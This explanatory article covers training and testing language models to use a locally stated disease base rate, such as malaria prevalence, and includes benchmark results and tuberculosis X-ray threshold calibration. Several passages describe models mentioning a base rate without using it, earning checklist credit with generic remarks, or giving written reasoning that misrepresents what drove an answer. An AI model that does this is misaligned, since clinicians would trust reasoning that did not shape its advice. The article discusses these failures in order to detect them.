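|---|---|---|
| Always | 16% | 86% |
| 80% of the time | 54% | 83% |
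| 50% of the time | 74% | 74% |

If the sentence is always right, the model learns to rely on it completely. If it is right half the time, it carries no information about the clinic, and the best answer is the pooled 74%, whatever figure the sentence gives. The model also can't learn to use a figure that never varies, because training includes no examples of what a different figure would mean.

If a sentence stating the local rate is right 80% of the time, it should get partial weight, but less than one might expect, because a positive test is evidence that a stated rate of 1% is wrong. Of the 1,022 positive tests among records that state 1%, 550 come from mislabelled patients at the clinic where the rate is 25%.

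The response slope measures this weight as the change in the log-odds of a model's answer when the log-odds of the stated base rate change by one unit. The slope is 1 in the first row, 0.4 in the second and 0 in the third.

A model may also learn to ignore a true figure if the cases are too easy. With a test that was 99.99% accurate, a positive result would mean a 99% chance of malaria at the first clinic and more than 99.9% at the second, so reading the figure would hardly reduce the penalty. Exam cases are often this easy because exam writers choose findings that point to one disease.

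This argument describes the best possible answers, which real models only approximate. For instance, *Everything Is Prediction* notes that models' predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt, although that order should make no difference to an ideal Bayesian.

### The weight that ordinary training produces

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured how strongly six small open models respond to a stated base rate. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20% or 80%. For an ideal observer, moving from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to the log-odds that any given text is by an AI. Laubrock read the answers from the models' next-word probabilities, without having the models reason first.

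Before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models' answers moved by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Afterward, five of the six models' answers moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the sixth's still moved by a little under half. To illustrate these slopes, suppose a model answers 50% for the nurse's patient when the stated malaria rate is 5%. If the rate changes to 20%, the answer should rise to 83%. With a slope of 0.5 it would rise to only 69%, and with a slope of 2 it would rise to 96%.

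The overreaction also depended on wording. When the prompt named the share of human texts first, the shift in Google's Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Part of the overreaction may be general overconfidence, because the post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds to the texts themselves. Either way, post-training greatly changed how much weight the models gave a stated figure, probably unintentionally.

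### Training data with many base rates

Following the log-loss argument, a developer could set the weight deliberately by starting with cases whose diagnosis is known, such as 1,000 feverish patients with malaria and 1,000 without. For an imaginary clinic with a malaria rate of 5%, the developer draws 5 patients from the first group for every 95 from the second. For a clinic with a rate of 40%, the developer draws 40 for every 60. Each prompt states the clinic's rate and describes one patient, and the model has to predict the diagnosis. Patients with a positive test have malaria 50% of the time at the first clinic and 93% at the second. Only the stated rate distinguishes the two clinics, so the model has to use it to reduce its loss.

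Iqbal and colleagues resampled their test data in much the same way. They drew the class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two classes. One setting controlled how far the draws differed from the original frequencies. Training would need wide draws, including rates well below 1%, to cover the whole range users might report. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work, which is that the best predictor for a mixture of tasks adapts quickly to whichever task it is given.

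The developer should make some of the stated rates false and leave the outcomes unchanged. If the false rates are picked at random, the model can learn only to discount every stated rate equally. To do better, it needs cues that predict which rates are wrong. Suppose half the prompts support the rate with a count of patients, and these rates are always right, while the rest are right 60% of the time. Overall, 80% of the rates are still right, as in the second row of the table, but the best answers are different.

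| What the prompt gives | Best answer if the rate is 1% | Best answer if the rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A rate with a count | 16% | 86% |
| A rate alone | 69% | 78% |

No cue should perfectly predict whether a figure is right, though. If every counted figure were true, the model would learn to fully trust anyone who made up a count, so some counted figures should be false. The errors should resemble those that users make, such as quoting a rainy-season rate in the dry season or applying the rate among tested patients to everyone with a fever. Some prompts should also contain irrelevant percentages, like the rate of another disease. Otherwise the model may learn to move its answer towards any percentage it reads.

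### Where such data can mislead

Resampling shows the model the same patients many times, and a model that memorises their diagnoses can predict those diagnoses without using the base rate. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that memorisation can begin early. It describes two models trained on short invented life stories that mentioned people's income, habits and illnesses. Early in training, the loss on new stories began to rise while the loss on the training stories kept falling. Developers can limit repeats and test the model during training on patients it hasn't seen.

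Training on invented patients avoids the shortage of real ones, but the invented patients may not resemble real ones. If a template gives every malaria patient chills, the model will learn too high a likelihood ratio for chills. It could then use the nurse's rate correctly and still overestimate her patient's risk.

In an experiment by Laubrock, training a model on one kind of text made it worse at judging another. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to the 20,000 conversations used to train OLMo 2 7B. The model's judgments improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but in chats it systematically rated human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Some features that indicated AI writing in the news texts indicated human writing in the chats.

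The resampling also assumes prior shift, meaning that malaria patients look the same at every clinic. The training data would therefore include no clinics where bed nets explain the low rate, or where missing parasite genes make negative tests less reliable. The developer also has to guess what share of future users' figures will be false. If half are false but only a fifth of those in the training data were, the model will rely on local figures too much.

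Training a model for one kind of decision can also make it worse at another. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, with Nimble-9B, a decision model that differs from it only by a small set of added weights. Nimble was better calibrated when sorting users' requests, but on financial news it scored 12 points lower on a 100-point accuracy measure that counts every class equally. A developer who trains a model on malaria rates therefore needs to check how the training affects its other answers.

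### Copying an ideal Bayesian's guesses

In the examples so far, a model learns from outcomes. A model can also be trained to copy the answers of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tried this on a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026).

In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The 624 simulated users each had different preferences, which the assistant had to infer from their choices. The ideal Bayesian program kept a probability for every possible set of preferences and updated it after each round. When tested on new flights after the fifth round, it picked the user's favourite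 81% of the time.

Language models did much worse, and most barely improved after the first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues then gave three small models two kinds of further training. One used conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The other used the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round, where random guessing would score 33%.

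| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

When data is limited, a model learns better from the Bayesian's guesses, even wrong ones, than from right answers, because the guesses are less noisy. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to learn, so it looks partly random, whereas the Bayesian's guess depends only on what the assistant has already seen. With unlimited data, training on right answers should lead to much the same recommendations, because under log loss the model would learn how often each flight turns out to be right. Reducing noise could also help at the 1% clinic, where a model could learn faster from the answer "16%" for every positive test than from a list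 of patients of whom about one in six has malaria.

The skill carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on. With hotels instead of flights, Gemma scored 53% after training on right answers and 66% after training on the Bayesian's guesses. In a simulated shop with real products, where Qiu and colleagues couldn't define an ideal Bayesian, the scores were 61% and 73%. Training directly on the shop gave even better results.

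When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well from the first round, because most people want similar things, such as cheaper flights, and the models' learned prior happened to fit those preferences. Only the trained models improved as they saw more of each person's choices.

### What the trained models encode

A model could copy a Bayesian's recommendations without tracking anything like probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the models from the earlier study, mainly Gemma. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma made the same recommendation as the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers.

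They then trained linear probes, simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would assign to the user's preferences. The probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model. In both trained versions, the probabilities became readable between layers 15 and 25 of the network's 42. The probes' estimates were closer to the ideal in the version that had copied the Bayesian.

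Information that can be read from a model's internal activity may still have no effect on its answer, so Tsvilodub and colleagues altered that activity. To make the model act as if a user liked long flights, for example, they averaged its activity over 500 conversations with such users and blended the average into its activity in a new conversation. They scored whether the model's recommendation changed when the ideal Bayesian's would have changed, and stayed the same when it would not. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.50. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model scored 0.52.

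The encoded probabilities therefore partly determine the Bayesian-taught model's choice. The researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 positions in the text to get this effect, since changing one layer at one position did nothing. The answer-trained model's low score is slightly ambiguous because they chose the layers and positions to suit the Bayesian-taught model.

They also put the probabilities found by the probes into the ideal Bayesian's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-taught model's agreement only from 84% to 86%, so that model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. The answer-trained model's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it held useful information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

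Both trained versions were overconfident. On average they gave their chosen flight a probability of 72–74%, while the ideal Bayesian gave its own choice 46%. One possible reason is that their training examples included the Bayesian's picks but not its probabilities. Overconfidence matters little when recommending flights, but a nurse may need to know whether the chance of malaria is 46% or 74%.

### From flights to stated base rates

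Neither study gave a model a stated base rate. The ideal Bayesian treated all 624 sets of preferences as equally likely at the start of every conversation. Other starting assumptions worked about as well, but the prompt didn't mention them. By the log-loss argument, this training doesn't reward a model for learning to read a base rate from its prompt.

Being good at learning from examples doesn't guarantee that a model will use a stated rate well. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models that saw a series of coin flips gave the flips more weight than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. A model like that might respond more to a list of the nurse's last 20 patients than to a rate she had calculated from 600.

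To bring the flight task closer to the nurse's problem, researchers could open each conversation with a figure, such as "70% of our customers want the cheapest flight". The figure would vary between conversations and sometimes be false. The ideal Bayesian would start from it with suitable caution, and the model would learn to copy the Bayesian's probabilities as well as its picks. Researchers would then have to test the model on something other than travel, such as feverish patients with a stated malaria rate. The transfer from flights to hotels is encouraging, but in both tasks the model infers preferences from choices. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the benefit extends to larger models or to models that reason before answering.

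### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Copying examples is awkward for a model that reasons first, because someone has to write out the reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model reason as it likes and rewarding only the final answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way with the reward

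1 − (stated probability − true probability)²

If the true probability is 16%, an answer of 16% gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 50% gets about 0.88. A clinic knows only whether each patient had malaria, but it can replace the true probability with 1 for patients who had it and 0 for those who didn't. The average reward is still highest when the answer matches the true frequency, so this is another proper scoring rule.

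Sun and colleagues used three tasks: tables of invented records, hail forecasts, and simulated clinical notes. They also tested whether the model chose the right action when false alarms and missed cases had different costs, the treatment-threshold problem that Pauker and Kassirer solved. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but often improved decisions much less. Rewarding only good decisions improved the model's actions but hardly improved its stated probabilities, so it had probably learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Splitting the training between the two rewards improved both the probabilities and the decisions.

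A model that has learned only the shortcut could give the nurse sound treatment advice but a misleading probability. A developer who wants the advice and the probability to follow her local rate should reward both, at many stated rates. In the table task, the model had to work out how common the outcome was from 300 earlier records, so even this study didn't train on a stated rate. The improvements carried over to new costs and to a third option, deferring the decision, but Sun and colleagues leave transfer between subjects to future work.

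A developer might also reward the model for mentioning base rates in its reasoning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, includes instructions for spotting every place where a line of reasoning brings in a prior, such as a disease's prevalence. The instructions could help a developer check a model's reasoning, but they would be a poor basis for a reward on their own, because a model can mention a prevalence that has no effect on its answer.

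### Adjusting how far a model relies on its context

Other researchers directly adjust how much a model relies on its prompt rather than its memory. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) controls this with a single number, and in most of the models tested, reliance on memory rose roughly in line with that number. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the difference between small helper models' outputs to shift a large model's output towards or away from the prompt, without changing the large model's weights.

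These methods take little compute, but no single level of reliance on the prompt suits the nurse's whole message. Her 20% should replace the model's own estimate of how common malaria is, but a claim in the same message that the test never fails should not replace what the model has learned about tests. Increasing reliance on the prompt would give both more weight. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the effect of conflicts between prompt and memory depends on the task, and that making a model rely more on its prompt can do harm when it should rely on its memory.

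A better control would depend on the source of each claim. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies how the stated authority behind a claim affects whether a model follows the context or its memory. It notes that earlier work had shown how to steer this choice by intervening on the model, but not whether the model chooses the same way without intervention. Training with false figures and informative cues doesn't require knowing this, because it rewards the right weighting without specifying where in the network it happens.

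### Writing one region's rates into the model

Nurses who don't know their local rate can't type it in, but a developer could train a model for their region. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) did this for East Africa in *Aletheia*, using a small version of Qwen that runs on an ordinary laptop without internet. They trained it on 27,000 examples. About 60% of these came from 50 handwritten case templates, which covered 50 conditions weighted by how common each is in East Africa.

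The system ranked the correct diagnosis first in 8 of 10 test cases and in the top three in all 10. With so few cases, the true rate of correct first choices could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The test cases also came from the same templates as the training data. The system's probabilities were off by an average of 27.5 percentage points, so the interface shows them as a ranking.

The training data make such errors likely. The researchers based the probabilities in the templates on their clinical knowledge, not on patient records. The weights for the conditions ranged only from 3 to 5. If these weights set how often each condition appeared, malaria was at most 1.7 times as common in the templates as the rarest condition, whereas real diseases can differ in frequency by factors of hundreds. A model trained with log loss learns the frequencies in its training data. *Epidemiology of Large Language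 Models* suggests the more faithful method of training on many individual stories in which each condition appears as often as it does in the population.

Even accurate regional rates go out of date and hide local differences, and a rate built into a model can't change with the seasons unless the model also uses the date. Training on one region could also make a model worse at using a nurse's own figure. If every training example reflects the same rates, a stated rate never helps to predict the outcome, so training doesn't teach the model to use it.

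*Cortex* (2026) describes in general terms how to move information from the prompt into a model's weights. The updated model should do as well without the information in its prompt as the old one did with it, and as well as before on everything else. The second condition is hard to meet for regional disease rates. A fever in Uganda and the same fever in Norway call for different answers, and a single set of weights can't give both if the prompt doesn't mention the country.

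### Leaving the arithmetic to a tool

A developer can also have the model read the nurse's message and pass the numbers to a calculator. Current models already get most of the arithmetic right when they write out their reasoning or run code, so the main advantage of a separate calculator is that the nurse can see which base rate and likelihood ratio went into the answer. She can also change either one without anyone retraining the model.

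The flight studies offer some support for this. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate each of a user's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a program choose the flight from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation. It also worked better with the Bayesian-taught models than with the others, because the program can't correct errors in the ratings.

Walusimbi and colleagues used ordinary code for another task they didn't trust the model to do. A separate program screens each request and blocks questions about drug doses before they reach the model, since a small model might ignore an instruction not to answer them. A developer could likewise write code that always applies a confirmed local rate, instead of relying on the model to do so.

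But the program can apply a rate correctly only if the model has identified what the rate describes. If the nurse gives the rate for everyone in her district, and the model passes it on as the rate among feverish patients, the tool will greatly underestimate her patient's risk. To prevent this error, the model has to identify the right group or prompt the nurse to specify it, and it can learn to do so from training examples that include the same mistake.

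## Testing whether the local figure was used

A language model can quote the nurse's 20% and still base its answer on its own estimate. The most direct test is to ask the same question with a different rate and see how much the answer changes.

### Changing only the stated rate

The tester writes versions of one patient's case that differ only in the stated base rate. Each version goes into a new chat so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The tester then calculates the response slope from the log-odds of the stated rates and of the answers.

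Suppose the patient's symptoms and test result together have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the model uses the stated local rate, it should answer 4%, 17%, 50% and 80% for rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The table compares these answers with three other ways a model might answer.

| Stated rate | Full use of the rate | 70% trust in the rate | Weak response | Repeats the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 30% | 1% |
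| 5% | 17% | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 42% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| **Response slope** | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1 |

A slope of 1 is right when the figure is sound and doesn't depend on evidence already in the case. A slope of 0 means the model ignored the figure. The weak responder's slope is 0.18, because the log-odds of its answer rise by only 0.85 while the log-odds of the stated rate rise by 4.60. It overstates the risk almost eightfold at the 1% clinic, even though its answers rise in the right order and look sensible one at a time.

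When the source is doubtful, the right slope lies between 0 and 1. The model with 70% trust in the stated rate gives the remaining 30% of the weight to its own rate of 5%. Its slope is about 0.5 between stated rates of 1% and 5% and about 0.8 above that, because the fallback keeps its estimate from dropping very low. It's hard to say what the slope should be for a vague report, so the tester can use a reliable figure instead. If the prompt says that microscopy found malaria in 6, 30, 120 or 300 of the clinic's last 600 feverish patients, the slope should be close to 1.

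The model that repeats the rate also has a slope of 1, though it ignores the patient. To catch this, the tester subtracts the log-odds of the stated rate from the log-odds of the answer. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the difference should be 1.39 at every rate, but for the model that repeats the rate it is always 0. For the weak responder it falls from 3.75 to 0, as if the same evidence had a likelihood ratio of 42 at one clinic and was uninformative at another.

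Answers also vary from run to run. If they typically vary by 0.5 in log-odds (roughly from 38% to 62% around an average of 50%), a slope based on four answers has a standard error of about 0.15, so a measured slope of 0.18 could easily occur when the true slope is 0. Ten runs at each rate cut the error to about 0.05. Using many patients, as Zeng and Zhang did when they planted risk estimates in intensive-care records, also helps.

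When a model gives advice without a probability, the tester can look for the stated base rate at which the advice changes. If treatment is worthwhile above a 25% chance of malaria, the advice for this patient should change at a base rate of about 8%. The weak responder would recommend treatment at all four rates.

### Four controls

A model that moves its estimate towards any percentage in its prompt could also get a good slope, so the tester needs cases where the estimate should move less or not at all.

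| Control | Example | Correct response | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant number | "20% of our patients pay by card" | No change | Moving towards any percentage |
| Another region | The malaria rate in a distant country | Little or no change | Not checking whom the rate describes |
| Implausible figure | "80% of our feverish patients have malaria" | Strong doubt, or a question | Believing whatever the user types |
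| Decisive evidence | Findings with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 | Same diagnosis at every rate | Letting the base rate outweigh the patient |

The tester should vary the irrelevant number as widely as the real rate. If a model's slope is 0.9 for the malaria rate and 0.6 for card payments, most of its apparent skill comes from copying numbers. A rate from another region is harder to judge because a neighbouring district's rate deserves some weight, so a rate from a distant country with a different climate makes a cleaner test.

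In the earlier example, doubt about a report of 80% cut the blended base rate to 9%. With this patient's evidence, the blended rate gives a 29% chance of malaria, whereas using the reported 80% unadjusted gives 94%. The tester should score implausible figures separately, because including them would lower the slope of a model that correctly discounted them.

With decisive evidence, the probability should be 99% at a base rate of 1% and 99.99% at a base rate of 50%. The slope is still 1 in theory, but few models give probabilities precise enough to show it, so it is better to check the diagnosis. A model that names another disease at the 1% clinic has given the base rate too much weight.

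### Changing the evidence instead

The tester can also hold the background fixed and change what is wrong with the patient. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this, though neither states a base rate. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In each pair, a language model rewrote the decisive findings of the original case to point to a different disease and left the rest unchanged. The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the tested model repeats that diagnosis on the changed version.

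*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) used 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, written by a three-person medical team. Its bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case, not just the old diagnosis. The last column of the table uses this broader measure for both benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Original case right | Both cases right | Changed case wrong after solving the original |
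|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MedEinst | 54.3% | 15.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedEinst | 53.6% | 11.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MedEinst | 42.1% | 12.4% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | MamaBench | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | MamaBench | 77.4% | 57.6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MamaBench | 82.0% | 60.8% | 26% |

The newer GPT and Claude models did much better on MamaBench than their predecessors did on MedEinst, but the cases differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to the models. Chen and colleagues picked cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data, so even the originals were hard. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and passed 96.1% of them, so faulty cases probably don't explain most of the errors.

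Many errors did come from sticking to the old diagnosis. GPT-5 did this in 51.9% of the pairs whose original it had solved, and named a third disease in another 19%. Chen and colleagues' figures don't quite support their argument that more capable models fall into this trap more often because they have stronger expectations. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of only 36.7%, but mainly because it gave other wrong answers. It solved just 21% of the changed cases after solving the original, compared with 29% for GPT-5.

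Adewuyi and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by changing how a model searches for information. The two cases in a pair are so alike that an ordinary search returns nearly the same documents for both. Their system lists the separate facts in the patient's story, runs extra searches for any that the first results don't cover, and instructs the model to account for every key finding. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system cut failed pairs from about 46 to 36. Similarly, a chatbot could miss a local malaria bulletin if it searches for general guidance on fever and not for the patient's location.

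A tester could adapt these benchmarks to base rates by stating the same local rate in both versions of a case and changing only the test result. With the malaria test used so far, going from a negative to a positive result should add 5.89 to the log-odds of malaria at every clinic. A model that only repeats the stated rate would give the same estimate for both results.

### Deleting one cue

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured which facts in a case push a model towards its answer. They split cases into facts and showed five small open models different combinations of them. For each combination, they calculated a margin by taking the log-probability the model gives one diagnosis and subtracting that of its closest rival.

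Some cases mentioned a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. In one example, deleting the family history lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin by 9.50 but left its diagnosis unchanged. In another, it lowered BioMistral-7B's margin by 6.13 and changed the diagnosis. Someone who looked only at Qwen's diagnosis would have concluded that the family history made no difference. The margins aren't calibrated, so they don't show how much a patient's probability of disease should change.

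A family history works much like a base rate, because it affects how likely a disease is before anyone considers the symptoms. In the dataset that Liao and colleagues studied most closely, only 4% of the effects they recorded involved such background facts. But those effects were on average about twice as large as those of findings that directly supported the diagnosis.

A large effect can be valid. Deleting information about the skin lowered the margin for lupus by 7.50, which makes sense because lupus often causes a rash. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong effects and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects involved absent findings. In one, "no recent travel" made an asthma attack seem more likely.

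Changing a base rate is a better test of whether the model used it than deleting it. If the nurse writes 20% and the model would have assumed 20% anyway, deleting her figure won't change the answer, even if the model used it. Deletion can also change the answer simply by altering the prompt. When Liao and colleagues replaced facts with a "not specified" statement instead of removing them, suspicious effects in BioMistral fell from 1.38 per case to 0.15.

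### Measuring the shift in a model's answers

A model usually gives some probability to several answers, and a local figure can change those probabilities without changing the top answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score that measures the whole shift. For each possible answer, let p be its probability without the added context and q its probability with it. Then:

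persuasion score = sum over all answers of q × log(q/p)

A persuasion score of 0 means the context changed nothing. Suppose a stated rate raises a model's probability of malaria from 50% to 80%. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the same rate had lowered the probability to 20%, the score would also be 0.19. The score shows whether a figure had an effect, but not whether it moved the probability in the right direction.

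Du and colleagues tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters, all now old. For nearly every type of question, statements about the person or place in the question shifted the answers more than statements about a different person or place. This comparison resembles the control with a rate from another region, and even these models mostly passed. In the one model that the researchers examined in detail, answers about well-known subjects were harder to shift. If current models behave the same way, a figure from a nurse in a famous city may shift the answer less than one from a nurse in a little-known village, even if both counted equally carefully.

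*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far the context moves a model toward or away from an answer the tester chooses. In the simplest version, the score is the change in that answer's probability. If the target is "malaria", a rise from 50% to 80% scores +0.30 and a fall from 50% to 20% scores −0.30.

Numerical answers can earn partial credit for being closer to the correct answer. Suppose the model would answer 17% using its own 5% prior, but the correct answer using the nurse's 20% figure is 50%. An answer of 40% cuts the error from 33 percentage points to 10 and earns a positive score. An answer of 83% overshoots, leaving the error at 33 points, and scores 0, the same as if the model had ignored her figure. The response slope distinguishes these last two cases because it is 0 when the model ignores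 the figure and about 2 when it overshoots to 83%.

The targeted score can show effects that don't appear in the top answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information influenced a model more at the start or end of a passage than in the middle, but the model's top answers didn't show this. A tester should therefore also try the local rate in different parts of the nurse's message, which shouldn't change the slope.

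### Mentioning a rate without using it

Benchmarks often grade a reply against a checklist, which can reward a model for using the right words. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded replies to 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with its own 30 yes-or-no criteria. The doctors who wrote the criteria could draw on a list of 73 general questions, including whether the reply reflects regional disease patterns, such as locally common infections.

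A model could earn this credit by adding "malaria is common in this region" to a list of diagnoses that it gives in the same order everywhere. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, and their method couldn't detect it because the main grader, GPT-5.1, gets only one reply and one criterion at a time. A better criterion would use two versions of the case, with stated rates of 5% and 20%, and give credit only if the probabilities or the ranking changed correctly.

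Their results suggest that models can earn credit more easily with general remarks. Across 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across many cases, such as disclaimers and safety checks, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the particular case.

Checklists can also miss a rate that affected the answer. A doctor in a malarial district may order a malaria test without writing down how common malaria is. Physicians who answered 285 of the cases for Zheng and colleagues met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average, so experts leave a lot unsaid too.

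Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it used the local figure. Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors on their benchmark into three kinds. GPT-5 overlooked the decisive finding in about 35% of them, acknowledged it but analysed it too little in about 43%, and explained it away in about 22%. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of a smaller group, but the three add up to 100%. If all three are shares of the total errors, GPT-5 acknowledged the finding in nearly two thirds of them. Liao and colleagues chose not to rely on models' explanations because earlier research had found that written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer.

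A tester who can edit a model's reasoning can check directly whether it used the local figure. Suppose the model has written, "With a base rate of 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4." The tester changes this to 5% and 1 to 19, then lets the model finish. An answer of 17% means the written step affected the result. If the model still answers 50%, it got that number some other way, perhaps by going back to the 20% in the nurse's message, so the tester should change the rate there as well and see whether the answer changes. Some commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so testers can't edit it this way, but they can still run the slope test.

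### Checking predictions at each site

Tests before release can't cover every clinic, but once a model is in use, a developer can compare its average predicted risk with the observed rate at each site. Suppose two clinics each see 400 feverish patients in a month, and the model's predicted risk of malaria averages 12% at both. At one clinic, 84 patients (21%) turn out to have malaria, and at the other, 12 do (3%). With 400 patients, chance would rarely move the observed rate by more than about 3 percentage points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Pooling the clinics would hide both gaps, because the combined observed rate is 96 in 800, or 12%.

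The observed rate has to include patients the model did not flag. Suppose a clinic has 400 patients, tests only the 100 whom the model flags, and finds 60 cases. It would then record a rate of 15%. If it also tests a random 60 of the other 300 and finds 4 cases, those 300 probably include about 20 cases, and the true rate is closer to 20%.

A change of season is a good test of whether the model uses the local rate. If the nurse's stated rate rises from 5% to 20% when the rains begin, the model's average prediction should rise too. An average that merely matches the clinic's rate doesn't show this, because the rate the model learned in training may happen to fit that clinic. If the average is wrong at one site but the disease looks the same there as elsewhere, the prior-shift formula can correct it.

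Confirmed diagnoses take time, but a clinic can immediately measure the share of patients who cross the threshold for treatment. A sudden rise in that share may mean that malaria is spreading, that the clinic is seeing sicker patients, or that someone has updated the software. If the local rate given to the model quadruples and the share doesn't change, the model may not be using that rate.

### Local thresholds for tuberculosis X-rays

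Tuberculosis programmes face these problems with software that reads chest X-rays. The software gives each image an abnormality score, often from 0 to 100, and people who score above a threshold get further tests, such as a laboratory sputum test. Many products come without a recommended threshold, so each programme has to set its own.

The WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* distinguishes screening, which looks for disease in people who haven't sought care, from triage of patients who come to a clinic. Tuberculosis typically affects less than 5% of people in screening and 10–20% in triage. Suppose a threshold has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme with a rate of 1%, 306 would need further tests and 9 of them would have tuberculosis, or one in 34. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic with a rate of 15%, 390 would need further tests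 and 135 of them would have it, or about one in three. A programme with few laboratory tests might accept this threshold for triage but not for screening.

Adjusting for prevalence alone isn't enough. Screening finds more people at an early stage, whose X-rays look different, and the WHO notes that reaching the same sensitivity may therefore take a different threshold. A programme also can't put a score straight into Bayes' rule, because the scores aren't probabilities. According to the Stop TB Partnership, a score of 30 from one product doesn't mean the same likelihood of tuberculosis as a score of 30 from another, and versions of the same product can differ too.

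The WHO advises calibrating detection thresholds locally. Its 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, describes how to compare scores with laboratory results from local people. An online tool then calculates the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and cost of follow-up tests at each threshold. The choice of threshold depends on the programme's goals and budget, as in Pauker and Kassirer's formula.

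Calibration requires testing more people where tuberculosis is rare. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 confirmed cases. A study that tests everyone would need about 930 people if 15% of them have tuberculosis, but 14,000 if 1% do. The Stop TB Partnership lists less demanding strategies, from "set and forget" to adjusting the threshold repeatedly as results come in.

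Incomplete testing also affects the research behind these thresholds. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) points out that many screening studies offered sputum tests to people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. As a result, little is known about the software's accuracy in people with mildly abnormal X-rays and no symptoms, who matter most when a programme decides how low to set the threshold.

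The WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with those of human readers and laboratory tests after the first calibration, and to track the share of images the software classifies as abnormal. If that share doubles in the week after a software update, the new version is a more likely cause than an outbreak, and the programme should recalibrate before relying on the old threshold again.
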